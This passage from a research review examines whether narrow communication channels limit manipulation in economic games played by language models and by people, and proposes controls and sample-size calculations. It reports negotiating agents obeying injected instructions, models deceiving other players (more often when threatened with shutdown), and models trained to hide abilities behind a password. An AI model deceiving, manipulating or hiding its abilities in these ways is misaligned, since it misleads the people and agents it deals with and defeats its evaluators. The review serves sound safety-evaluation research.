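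The findings on agreement are consistent with Liang and Xu's, where words also led to more deals. Liang and Xu draw a contrast between their own models, which largely kept their bargaining habits without language, and the competition, where they say linguistic warmth drove the results. But Vaccaro and colleagues scored the prompts, and a prompt that asks for empathy may produce more generous offers as well as friendlier sentences. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could run the warm agents without messages or add warm wording to a cold agent's offers. The choice of model also limits the comparison, because GPT-4o-mini's shares shifted more than any other model's when Liang and Xu removed the words. Style may therefore matter less to more capable models.

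Vaccaro and colleagues also report that prompt injection could be effective. In prompt injection, an agent writes text that the other model mistakes for an instruction and obeys. This requires a text channel, so an offer form that accepts only numbers would prevent it, though sellers might still manipulate buyers in other ways using numbers alone.

### Training models to use offers and words

When negotiators talk freely, a program often can't tell whether a price in a message is an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their models separate commands for making a binding offer, answering an offer and sending a non-binding message.

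A buyer and a seller negotiate over one item. Only the buyer knows the most it can pay, b, and only the seller knows the least it can accept, s. If they agree on a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. For example, if b = 100 and s = 60, a price of 90 gives the buyer 10 and the seller 30. In some games b is below s, so any deal would lose money for at least one side, and the right outcome is no deal.

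Five leading models played 15,000 negotiations, with each model buying from and selling to every other. The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling and then made measured concessions. It got the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the success of hard bargaining to price discrimination, charging more to buyers who are willing to pay more. A seller who starts high and comes down slowly can sell early to an eager buyer at a high price and later to a reluctant one at a lower price. Each refusal suggests that the buyer values the item less, so refusals, like offers, carry information. Liang and Xu saw a similar pattern in Gemini-3-Pro, which claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offers and did best against the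 other companies' models.

The two studies seem to disagree about basic competence. Bergemann and colleagues report that leading models accept deals that lose them money, whereas Liang and Xu's most capable models never did so against copies of themselves. But a profitable deal always existed in Liang and Xu's game, so a model could avoid losses without ever having to walk away.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training them to imitate records of simulated negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a leading model then restored the deal rate but lost some of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

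The models could send messages throughout, so these results don't show whether they improved their offers or their messages. An experimenter could find out by following Lowe and colleagues' advice to train a second set of models without the message channel.

### Proposals that nobody enforces

Players can also use words to propose an agreement that the rules give them no way to make binding. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), two traders know the true value of an asset and choose how much of it to buy or sell. Large orders move the price against both of them. If each trader acts in its own interest, it orders 0.71 units for every unit of value. If both ordered only 0.53, each would earn one-eighth more, but either could then gain by quietly ordering more. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trader's promise to order less gives a self-interested partner no reason to do the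 same in a single round, though the threat of punishment could in a repeated market.

Tran and Yu let traders based on Qwen3-8B send one short message per period. The traders proposed acting together in 79% to 84% of cases, but none threatened to punish a partner who stopped cooperating. To test whether they would punish anyway, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to order more aggressively for one period, and compared the other trader's behaviour in the two markets. The other trader didn't respond. The test can detect punishment, since traders whose prompts told them to punish did react.

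This shows only that nothing enforced the traders' talk of cooperation. The messages may still have affected how much they ordered. The contrast with Liang and Xu's game may come partly from the rules, since a retailer in that game can accept a proposal and bind both sides, but the traders had no way to do this. Successful coordination between the traders would also have done harm, because their extra profit would have come from others in the market.

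Copying a running game could also provide the missing test for manipulation in bargaining. Suppose a seller offers a high-demand buyer 80 units for $3,800 and says this is its final price. The buyer expects to take in about $4,561, so accepting earns it $761. The experimenter delivers the message in one copy of the negotiation, withholds it in the other, and runs both to the end. Suppose the buyer accepts in the first copy, but in the second it refuses and gets an even split one round later. The split earns it about $1,080, or $972 after applying a patience factor of 0.9, so the message cost it $211. If the seller instead refuses to go lower in the second copy and the buyer accepts the same terms two rounds later, the message saved the buyer the money it would have lost to the delay.

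## Experiments with human players

A language model's response to a message is a poor guide to how a person would respond. Economists have run the same kinds of comparison on people for decades, using closed, preset and open channels and usually paying players according to their scores.

### Free and preset promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students anonymously for a game of trust. Player A chooses Out, which gives both players $5, or In, which leaves the outcome to player B. B can then choose Don't Roll, which gives B $14 and A nothing, or Roll, which gives B $10 and lets a die decide A's payoff. A gets nothing if the die shows 1 and $12 otherwise, an average of $10. Each pair plays once. Nobody tells A what B chose, and an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B chose Don't Roll or the die showed 1, so B can break a promise to roll without A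 finding out.

If B cares only about money, B never rolls, and if A expects this, A stays out, with or without messages. To test this prediction, Charness and Dufwenberg let B write A any message on a sheet of paper before A chose. In another version, A wrote to B instead. Charness and Dufwenberg later reduced B's channel to one bit in *Broken Promises* (2008), where B could send either a sheet with the sentence "I promise to choose Roll" or a blank one.

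The reported choices imply the average earnings in the last two columns, counting a roll as $10 for A.

| Channel | A chose In | B chose Roll | Both | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 20% | $4.22 | $9.20 |
| Preset promise from B | 52% | 58% | 29% | $5.31 | $8.52 |
| Free message from B | 74% | 67% | 50% | $6.31 | $9.64 |
| Free message from A | 67% | 39% | 26% | $4.24 | $10.02 |

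Free messages from B helped both players, and most of the gain went to A, the receiver. Without messages, an A who chose In averaged $3.60, less than A would have earned by staying out. With free messages, the average rose to $6.77. When Charness and Dufwenberg made trust less attractive by raising the payoff for staying out to $7, messages still increased the share of pairs in which both players cooperated, from 8% to 31%.

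Across these two versions, 38 As chose In after reading a promise. Eight of them still got nothing because their partner chose not to roll. They could have kept $5 or $7 by staying out.

The preset promise did not make A any more trusting than silence did. B rolled somewhat more often, but the samples are too small to rule out chance. The gap between 29% and 50% for both players cooperating is only just large enough to be convincing. (*Broken Promises* gives the silent rate as 24.7%, which is what the separate choices of A and B would produce if the pairs had formed differently. The actual pairs cooperated 20% of the time.)

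Charness and Dufwenberg also added a line to the preset version's instructions telling everyone that the promise was not binding. The free version had no such line, although the experimenters usually made the same point when players asked. The warning may have made A more suspicious, so part of the gap between the two versions could come from it rather than from players being unable to write their own messages.

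### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. Suppose B thinks that A puts the probability of a roll at τ. A then expects $10τ, and B feels guilt worth γ × 10τ dollars for not rolling, where γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt. B rolls if

14 − 10γτ < 10.

Suppose B has γ = 0.6. If B thinks A puts the probability of a roll at 0.5, the guilt from not rolling is equivalent to losing $3, so not rolling is still worth $11 to B. If a promise raises that probability to 0.8, the guilt is equivalent to losing $4.80, not rolling is worth only $9.20, and B rolls. On this account, a promise influences its sender by changing what the sender thinks the other player expects. A preset sentence might fail because neither player thinks it raises anyone's expectations.

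The players' guesses fit this account. When B could send free-form messages in the $5 version, Bs who rolled guessed on average that A put the chance of a roll at 73%, compared with 45% for Bs who didn't. But a person who has decided to roll may assume that others expected it. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, Vanberg (2008) ran an experiment to separate the effect of expectations from that of having promised, and found that changed expectations could not explain why people kept promises. He concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake.

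It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from promising. Bs who wrote a promise rolled 79% of the time, compared with 33% for those who didn't, but people who intend to roll may be more willing to promise it. Ismayilov and Potters ran a version of the control that the one-word Stag Hunt lacked. Their players wrote messages that the experimenters did not always deliver. Players who wrote promises were more trustworthy even when the message never arrived, and delivering a message made its writer more trustworthy whatever it contained. A promise may therefore identify a trustworthy person without making anyone more trustworthy, while some of the effect comes from contact of any kind.

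The basic finding has held up better than the explanation for it. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under double-blind rules, which remove the worry that players kept promises to impress the experimenter. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

### Numbers, chat and conversation

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, compared three channels in a public goods game. Four students each get $10 in experimental money per round, and each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every member of the group, the same rate as in Madmoun and Lahlou's version. Each player therefore ends the round with $10 if nobody contributes and $16 if everyone contributes everything. The groups played ten rounds with one of these channels:

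- On the numerical channel, players typed a possible contribution before every round and could revise it as they saw the others' numbers.
- In the chat room, anonymous players typed freely before rounds 1, 4 and 7. A monitor blocked threats, offers of side payments and clues to identity.
- In the face-to-face version, each group talked for five minutes before round 1 and then played without further contact.

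Other groups had the same channels and could also pay 25 cents to take a dollar from another player. The last column covers these groups.

| Channel | Average contribution | Contribution in round 10 | Average earnings | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.75 | $1.94 | $12.85 | $6.93 |
| Numbers | $4.68 | $1.95 | $12.89 | $6.72 |
| Chat | $8.14 | $5.21 | $14.88 | $9.59 |
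| Face to face | $9.62 | $7.81 | $15.77 | $9.77 |

The numbers had no net effect, although players could exchange them before every round and the face-to-face groups met only once. Lack of meaning can't explain this, because a typed "10" had an obvious interpretation, unlike the ten numbers in Buscemi and colleagues' games. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation, since an announcement between 0 and 10 can carry about 3.5 bits and "let's all give everything" needs far less.

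Players who could only type a number could state an intention but couldn't explain why the others should match it, and the chat messages suggest that this mattered. In about a quarter of the substantive messages, players discussed the best strategy, often by working out what everyone would earn if all four gave $10. In most of the others, they committed to that plan or encouraged the group.

Much of the benefit of conversation lasted into round 10, when players could no longer gain from a reputation for cooperating. Bochet and colleagues point out that the players all came from one university with about 5,800 undergraduates. Players who had met their group face to face might have expected to run into them again, which could partly explain why face-to-face conversation helped more than chat.

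People may have responded to the numbers even though the average showed no effect. In *Not just babble* (2009), a later study of numerical announcements in the same kind of game, players adjusted their own announcements and their real contributions to what others had announced, and paid to punish those whose announcements proved misleading. In *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren even found that numbers alone increased trust, trustworthiness or both in a two-person trust game, and that adding words produced a larger and more reliable effect.

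However, more contributions are not always better. Costa and Moreira (2012), in *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision*, studied a project that may be worthless to some of the people who could pay for it. In their laboratory games, messages helped mainly by letting both players withhold contributions when the project was worthless to at least one player. They also proved that, if players report truthfully, no finite number of possible messages improves on two in their game. The advantage of chat in Bochet and colleagues' game must come from something this kind of model leaves out.

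### Bargaining in person and in writing

In some bargaining games, people who can talk do better than equilibrium theory allows. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman had a buyer and a seller each submit one price at the same time, when neither knew what the item was worth to the other. A buyer who values the item at $60 might offer $50, and a seller who values it at $48 might ask for $55, so they miss a deal worth $12 to them together. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range and a deal splits the difference between the two prices, even the best equilibrium loses about 16% of the possible gains to missed deals.

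Before submitting prices, some pairs talked in person, some exchanged written messages, and some had no contact. Communication helped the pairs do better than economic theory predicts. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found the same in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, especially when players talked face to face. They also found that players used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both valuations, which both then submitted. The buyer and seller above, for example, could both submit $54.

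To agree on such a price, players must reveal something about what the item is worth to them, although each could get a better price by misstating it. Economists call this overcommunication, because senders reveal more than self-interested players would in equilibrium. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between language models, high-demand buyers also seldom lied about demand.

Words also help bargainers outside the laboratory. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach a message to a price offer, while mobile app users could still send only the price. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues used this difference to estimate that messages reduced failed negotiations by 14% among those who used the option. Fewer failed negotiations don't show who gained, since a buyer may have agreed to a worse price.

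### Lies that Diplomacy players marked themselves

None of these experiments recorded whether players intended their messages to be truthful. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected that information from 12 online Diplomacy games with 17,289 messages. Senders had to mark each message as truthful or as a lie before the program delivered it, and receivers then marked whether it seemed to be a lie. A message that mixed truth with falsehood counted as a lie.

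In nine of the games, players marked 591 of their 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5%. Receivers suspected a similar number, 566, but mostly the wrong ones. In the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing, receivers caught only 42 of 207 lies, or 20%. (The text of the paper puts human detection at 93.9% of lies, which these counts contradict. That figure may be the share of all messages that receivers judged correctly.)

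When more than nine in ten messages are true, it is reasonable to trust nearly all of them, and that trust makes an occasional lie effective. In one game, Italy had grown so strong that the four other surviving players allied against it. Italy privately told each of them that it accepted a five-way draw. They believed this despite Italy's record of deception, and Italy then attacked and eliminated Austria.

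Peskov and colleagues also trained programs to spot lies. The best one used earlier messages and the relative strength of the two players, and caught 38 of the 207 lies. Only 10 of these were among the 42 that the human receivers caught, so the program and the receivers together found 70. The program was better at recognising vague excuses and grand promises about the future, while people did better with claims they could check by asking a third player. Limiting each player to a single partner would remove that check along with the extra messages.

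The setup may have affected both rates. Players competed for a $10 prize for the most successful lies, which gave them an extra reason to lie, and having to judge every message probably made receivers warier than usual. The marks also don't show whether receivers acted on the lies they believed, so a count of manipulation would have to combine the marks with the moves and their results.

Players marked their own messages as lies about three times as often as Wongkamjan and colleagues' program found broken commitments between human players, which was in 1.5% of messages. The games and players differed, but the program could also recognise only promises about moves, so it would probably have missed Italy's acceptance of a draw.

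### AI systems that persuade people

Cicero was less persuasive than human Diplomacy players, but it dates from 2022, and its opponents knew it was a program. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer systems were much more persuasive. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary participants, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

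The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, who had chosen their own issues, researched them in advance and practised live for hours, with £1,000 bonuses at stake. In a follow-up, the AI again beat the experts after they had used a coaching tool to practise against it, review their past performance and see what it would have written at key moments.

The researchers then restricted the AI's channel to human speed and message length, and the coached experts could match it. They conclude that its advantage came from supplying more information faster. This is direct evidence that the limits of a channel can affect how far an AI sways people. The AI faced both limits at once, however, so we can't tell which mattered more. An AI that matches a coached expert also still has a good deal of influence. To find out how much persuasion the limits removed, an experimenter would compare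 the limited AI with the unlimited one and with no conversation, on the same issues.

These conversations also had no payoff table. Whether a person benefits from changing their mind may depend on whether they read many accurate facts or false claims. The results therefore show persuasion but not manipulation as defined here.

### Transfer between people and models

The experiments with people and with models are most alike in the public goods game. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, which also allowed punishment, letting each model send one word raised contributions from 48% to 71%. In Bochet and colleagues' groups with punishment, people contributed 69% without communication, 67% when they could type numbers as pledges, and 96% when they could chat. But these experiments didn't test the one-word channel on people or typed pledges on models, so the difference could come from the channels as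 much as from the receivers. The punishment rules also differed.

People and models may also react differently to betrayal. In El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt, Mixtral and DeepSeek permanently stopped cooperating in every trial with a constant liar. The Diplomacy players kept believing Italy after it had broken promises for years of game time. An experimenter who tested only those two models might not expect a known liar to keep influencing people, as Italy did. The channels again differed, since the scripted liar could only repeat "stag", while Italy could apologise, explain and propose something new.

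A message that influences an AI player can also fail to influence a person. A language model may obey an instruction hidden in a message, as some of the negotiating agents did in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, while a person would more likely find it odd. Such an instruction can be short, so a length limit that takes away an AI's advantage over human persuaders might do little to protect another AI that reads the same channel.

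Giving human and model receivers the same messages would allow a fairer comparison. An experimenter could take the messages and blank sheets from Charness and Dufwenberg's 42 players in the $5 version, show each one to new human players and to several language models, all in the role of A, and compare how often they choose In. Repeating this with messages written by models would separate the effect of the writer from that of the reader. The human players would need real money at stake, while a model's prompt would have to give it some incentive to score well, and the experimenter can't fully remove this difference.

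## What a positive or a null result shows

Whether the receivers are people or models, an experiment on a restricted channel can support three claims of increasing strength:

1. The players use the channel.
2. Their use of it changes play.
3. The change benefits the sender at the receiver's cost.

Positive signalling is evidence that the sender is using the channel, and positive listening shows that the messages changed the receiver's choices. To show manipulation, an experimenter also needs both players' payoffs with the channel open and closed.

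If removing messages leaves the score unchanged, this doesn't show that players ignored the channel. Lowe and colleagues point out that players may do equally well without messages by following a learned convention.

A high rate of deception doesn't establish manipulation either. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four language models talk in free text and then choose among four rooms. A player who chooses one of the rooms loses a point. Each of the other three rooms has food worth 2 points to a player alone there, 1 point each to two players, and nothing to three or more. Only one player knows which room to avoid. Across eight recent models, that player deceived the others in 73% of 392 runs without being prompted to.

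Casey and colleagues count withholding the information as deception, but pure silence can't be manipulation as defined here, because it leaves the other players where a closed channel would have left them. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another player in the bad room, so its deception rate is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 proposed the bad room to another player in 90% of its runs, which looks much more like manipulation. To measure the harm, Casey and colleagues would need a version of the game without messages, but they don't list one.

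None of this requires the sender to intend harm. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found that models can produce deceptive-looking output without the mechanism researchers might assume is behind it. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew did affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
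|---|---|
| Silence: the sender writes, but the program doesn't deliver the message | The players would have moved that way anyway, or the prompt changed their play |
| Noise in the same format | Any message would have had the same effect |
| A real message from another match | The receiver reacts to typical wording, not to what this sender knows |
| A truthful sender | The receiver can't use the channel |
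| Free text | These players wouldn't manipulate each other through any channel |

The conditions with silence, noise and swapped messages protect against mistaken positive results. The conditions with a truthful sender and with free text help to explain a null result. If a receiver ignores free-text lies as well as one-word lies, the experimenter can't conclude that the one-word limit prevented manipulation.

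### Why a null result proves less

If a receiver reliably loses because it reads one-word messages, then one word is enough for this sender to manipulate this receiver in this game, even if other players fail to do the same. A null result may be due to the narrow channel, but it has several other possible causes.

The sender may not use its full ability. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game, with biases of up to 0.12. The models announced the true state plus their own bias, so a state of 0.40 became 0.52, instead of sending the vague messages that theory predicts. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned to undo the shift, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. When the prompt included the number of intervals in the best equilibrium, the models built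 for step-by-step reasoning stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models did so in at most 0.5%. Some models therefore had a strategic skill that they didn't use until prompted.

That game also couldn't have shown manipulation by exaggeration, because the biases were so small that even a receiver who believed every inflated figure would do better than one who got no message. In other games, lying doesn't benefit the sender, as with the constant liar in the one-word Stag Hunt. Incentives can greatly affect how often models deceive. *Lying to Win* (2026) reports no deception by any of three models in its baseline game. When the prompt added a threat of shutdown, Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived in 27% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did.

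A wary receiver can also produce a null result. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied how much a simulated customer initially trusted an agent. Among models that lied fairly often, the rate of lying stayed near 38% at all three levels of trust, but how often the lies succeeded and how often they were detected changed substantially. But wariness isn't always safe. In Casey and colleagues' game, players who challenged an honest warning entered the bad room twice as often as those who didn't.

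Sometimes the test itself fails. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes 11 models that had to produce output in a fixed format. Eight returned invalid output when limited to 1,500 tokens, but all 11 succeeded when the limit was 8,000. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found a similar fault in their own analysis. GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages at one bias level, but their program misread the format and classified it as a sender with only two intervals.

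### How much 50 failures prove

Suppose a sender tries to manipulate a receiver in 50 independent trials and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058. At 95% confidence, the experiment therefore still allows a success rate of about 6%. An agent that negotiates 1,000 times a day could succeed 58 times a day at that rate.

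If n trials produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The same uncertainty applies when a model deceives in every run. Three models in Casey and colleagues' study deceived in all 49 of their runs, which puts the lower limit on their deception rate at 93%.

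These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If an experimenter runs ten scenarios five times each, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the fifty runs count as only ten trials. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

The calculations also assume that the experimenter can recognise a success. Receivers often make the harmful choice without messages too, and then the experimenter can detect an effect only by comparing rates. If receivers make the harmful choice in 10 of 50 trials with the channel open and 10 of 50 with it closed, the estimated effect is zero, but the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

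### Giving the sender its best chance

More trials are a poor substitute for a stronger sender. Suppose we think a channel has a 50% chance of allowing manipulation, and that if it does, a sender that makes little effort would succeed in 1% of trials. Even if the channel allows manipulation, the probability of fifty failures is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so they lower our estimate only from 50% to 38%. With a sender that would succeed in 20% of trials, 14 failures lower it to 4%. Kaur makes the general point that the value of a null result in a safety test depends on how differently the test would turn out if the danger were real.

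She also qualifies the asymmetry between positive and null results. A reproduced success shows that a model can do something, no matter how many other attempts fail. But a long run of trials without a success can be strong evidence that the model rarely does it.

Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar aids improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Even a simple instruction can help, as the instruction to deceive did in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game.

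Experimenters should also let the sender think for as long as is useful, because the channel limits only what the sender can transmit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models far more tokens than tests usually allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on hard mathematics problems and by a similar amount on a test of expert knowledge. Newer models generally reached higher scores with the larger allowance, so a fixed limit may understate their abilities more. These tests didn't involve deception, but an experiment may similarly underrate a sender that has to pick its one word immediately.

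Prompts and extra time may still leave some abilities hidden. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Further training worked best, examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and altering the model's internal activity was not effective. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that even training has limits, because a model may perform a task better by some inhuman strategy than by imitating the human demonstrations it trains on. For a communication game, this is a reason to reward the sender for winning as well as train it on examples of persuasive messages.

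### Why results age

According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a late version of GPT-3 failed to carry out deception strategies even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 could do so. The earlier failure therefore did not reflect a limit on language models in general.

Many experiments on restricted channels used GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 or models of similar strength, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. *When Numbers Start Talking*, for example, uses GPT-4o as its reference model because the model's play is stable, which makes the effect of messages easier to see. But a stable model isn't necessarily a strong sender, and its failure to manipulate anyone doesn't show that a stronger model would also fail through the same channel.

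More capable models may not be more honest. Casey and colleagues tested two model families at three levels of capability, and deception didn't decrease in either family as capability rose. Claude Fable 5, the most capable Claude model they tested, deceived in every run. The models communicated in free text, so we don't know how they would behave if they could send only one word.

Positive results age too, because newer receivers may resist messages that fooled older ones. An experimenter can keep a result useful by saving the messages and the game. New receivers can then read the old messages, and new senders can write to the old receivers if those models are still available. These tests would show whether the senders or the receivers have changed. The mathematical results don't age this way. For example, a two-label channel carries at most one bit, however capable the sender is.

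### Routes outside the declared channel

Players can also influence each other without using the channel. In a repeated game, a move can serve as a threat or a peace offer. In Casey and colleagues' game, the program announces each vote for a room as soon as it registers, so a player can learn from the others' choices before voting. The game also runs in real time, so slower models send fewer messages, and a message's timing may carry information. Formatting, such as capital letters or spacing, can carry information even when the words are fixed. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* notes that trained agents often settle on non-verbal strategies even when they appear to be communicating.

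Such routes let more information through than the channel's nominal capacity. They can also hide an effect, because a "silent" group that still exchanges information is a poor baseline. The usual precautions are to convert messages to a standard format, deliver them at fixed times, and conceal moves until everyone has chosen. A direct check for leaks is whether the receiver's choices in the silent version still depend on something only the sender knows.

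### A complete design

Suppose a receiver can take a safe option worth 4 points or open one of four boxes. One box holds a prize worth 10 points to the receiver, and the other three are empty. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The sender gets 10 points if the receiver opens the sender's target box and nothing otherwise. The target is the prize box in 20% of trials and a randomly chosen empty box in the other 80%. The sender knows which box holds the prize and which is the target. The receiver knows only these rules, and each pair plays once.

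Without communication, opening a box at random earns the receiver 2.5 points on average, so it should take the safe 4 points instead. A self-interested sender always recommends its target, and a receiver who follows that advice finds the prize only 20% of the time and averages 2 points. The sender therefore benefits from misleading the receiver, but this works only if the receiver makes mistakes.

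The experimenter tests four channels:

- two labels, "1 or 2" and "3 or 4"
- four labels, one for each box
- any single word
- free text of up to 100 words

Each channel has five conditions. The program delivers the sender's message, withholds it, or replaces it with noise, a message from another match, or a truthful message about the prize. In the truthful condition, the receiver's prompt says that the message is true, since a wary receiver might otherwise ignore it.

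The table shows the average payoffs if the receiver takes the safe option when the sender is silent and believes any message it gets. When a message has two labels, the receiver randomly picks one of the two named boxes.

| Message | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Sender's own, two labels | 5 | 2.33 |
| Sender's own, other channels | 10 | 2 |
| From another match | 2.5 | 2.5 |
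| Truthful, two labels | 2.33 | 5 |
| Truthful, other channels | 2 | 10 |

An important control replaces the sender's message with one from another match. A trusting receiver loses 1.5 points with this substitute, because any recommendation persuades it to gamble. Only the sender's gain, which is 10 points with the real message and 2.5 with the substitute, shows that the real message steered the receiver to a particular box.

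Suppose the experimenter wants to detect manipulation even if only one receiver in ten follows the sender's advice and the rest play safe. With four labels or more, the average payoff then falls by 0.2, from 4 to 3.8, and individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1.4. The number of trials needed in each condition is about

n = ((2.50 + 0.84) × 1.4 / 0.2)² ≈ 547.

The 2.50 sets the chance of a false alarm at 1.25% per channel, or about 5% across all four, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss. With 550 trials in each of the 20 conditions, the experiment needs 11,000 receiver decisions. It needs only 2,200 sender messages, because the program can reuse them in the silent and swapped conditions. A pilot should check that receivers nearly always play safe in the silent condition. If they don't, payoffs will vary more and the experiment will need more trials.

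The experimenter should also decide in advance which results will count as uninformative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which deals with content moderation, recommends separating "no finding" from "uninformative" and defining the boundary before extracting the data. Here, a channel's result could count as uninformative if receivers earn no more than 4 points from messages they know to be true. It could count as "no finding" if the confidence interval excludes a loss of 0.2 or more.

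| Pattern of results | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| Truthful messages don't help the receiver | Uninformative, because the receiver can't use this channel |
| Truthful messages help, but the sender's own do no harm in any channel | This receiver resists this sender, and the narrow channels deserve no credit |
| Free text harms the receiver, but the labels do not | Limiting the channel to labels protected this receiver from this sender |
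| Four labels do as much harm as free text | Naming a box is enough, so this limit gave no protection |
| The receiver loses, but the sender gains no more than from swapped messages | The messages encouraged gambling but didn't steer it |
| The receiver earns more than 4 from the sender's own messages | The sender was often honest, so a more ruthless one still needs testing |

If the receiver resists even free text, the experimenter could train the sender to win and repeat the test. The experimenter could also leave the 80% figure out of the receiver's prompt, but then any loss might come from missing information rather than bad reasoning.

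Free text might also do more harm than a single word. Capacity in the narrow sense couldn't explain that difference, because one word can already name any of the four boxes. The extra harm would have to come from something that takes more than a word, such as a false reason for trusting the recommendation. The experimenter could test this by removing the reason from the message while keeping the recommended box the same.
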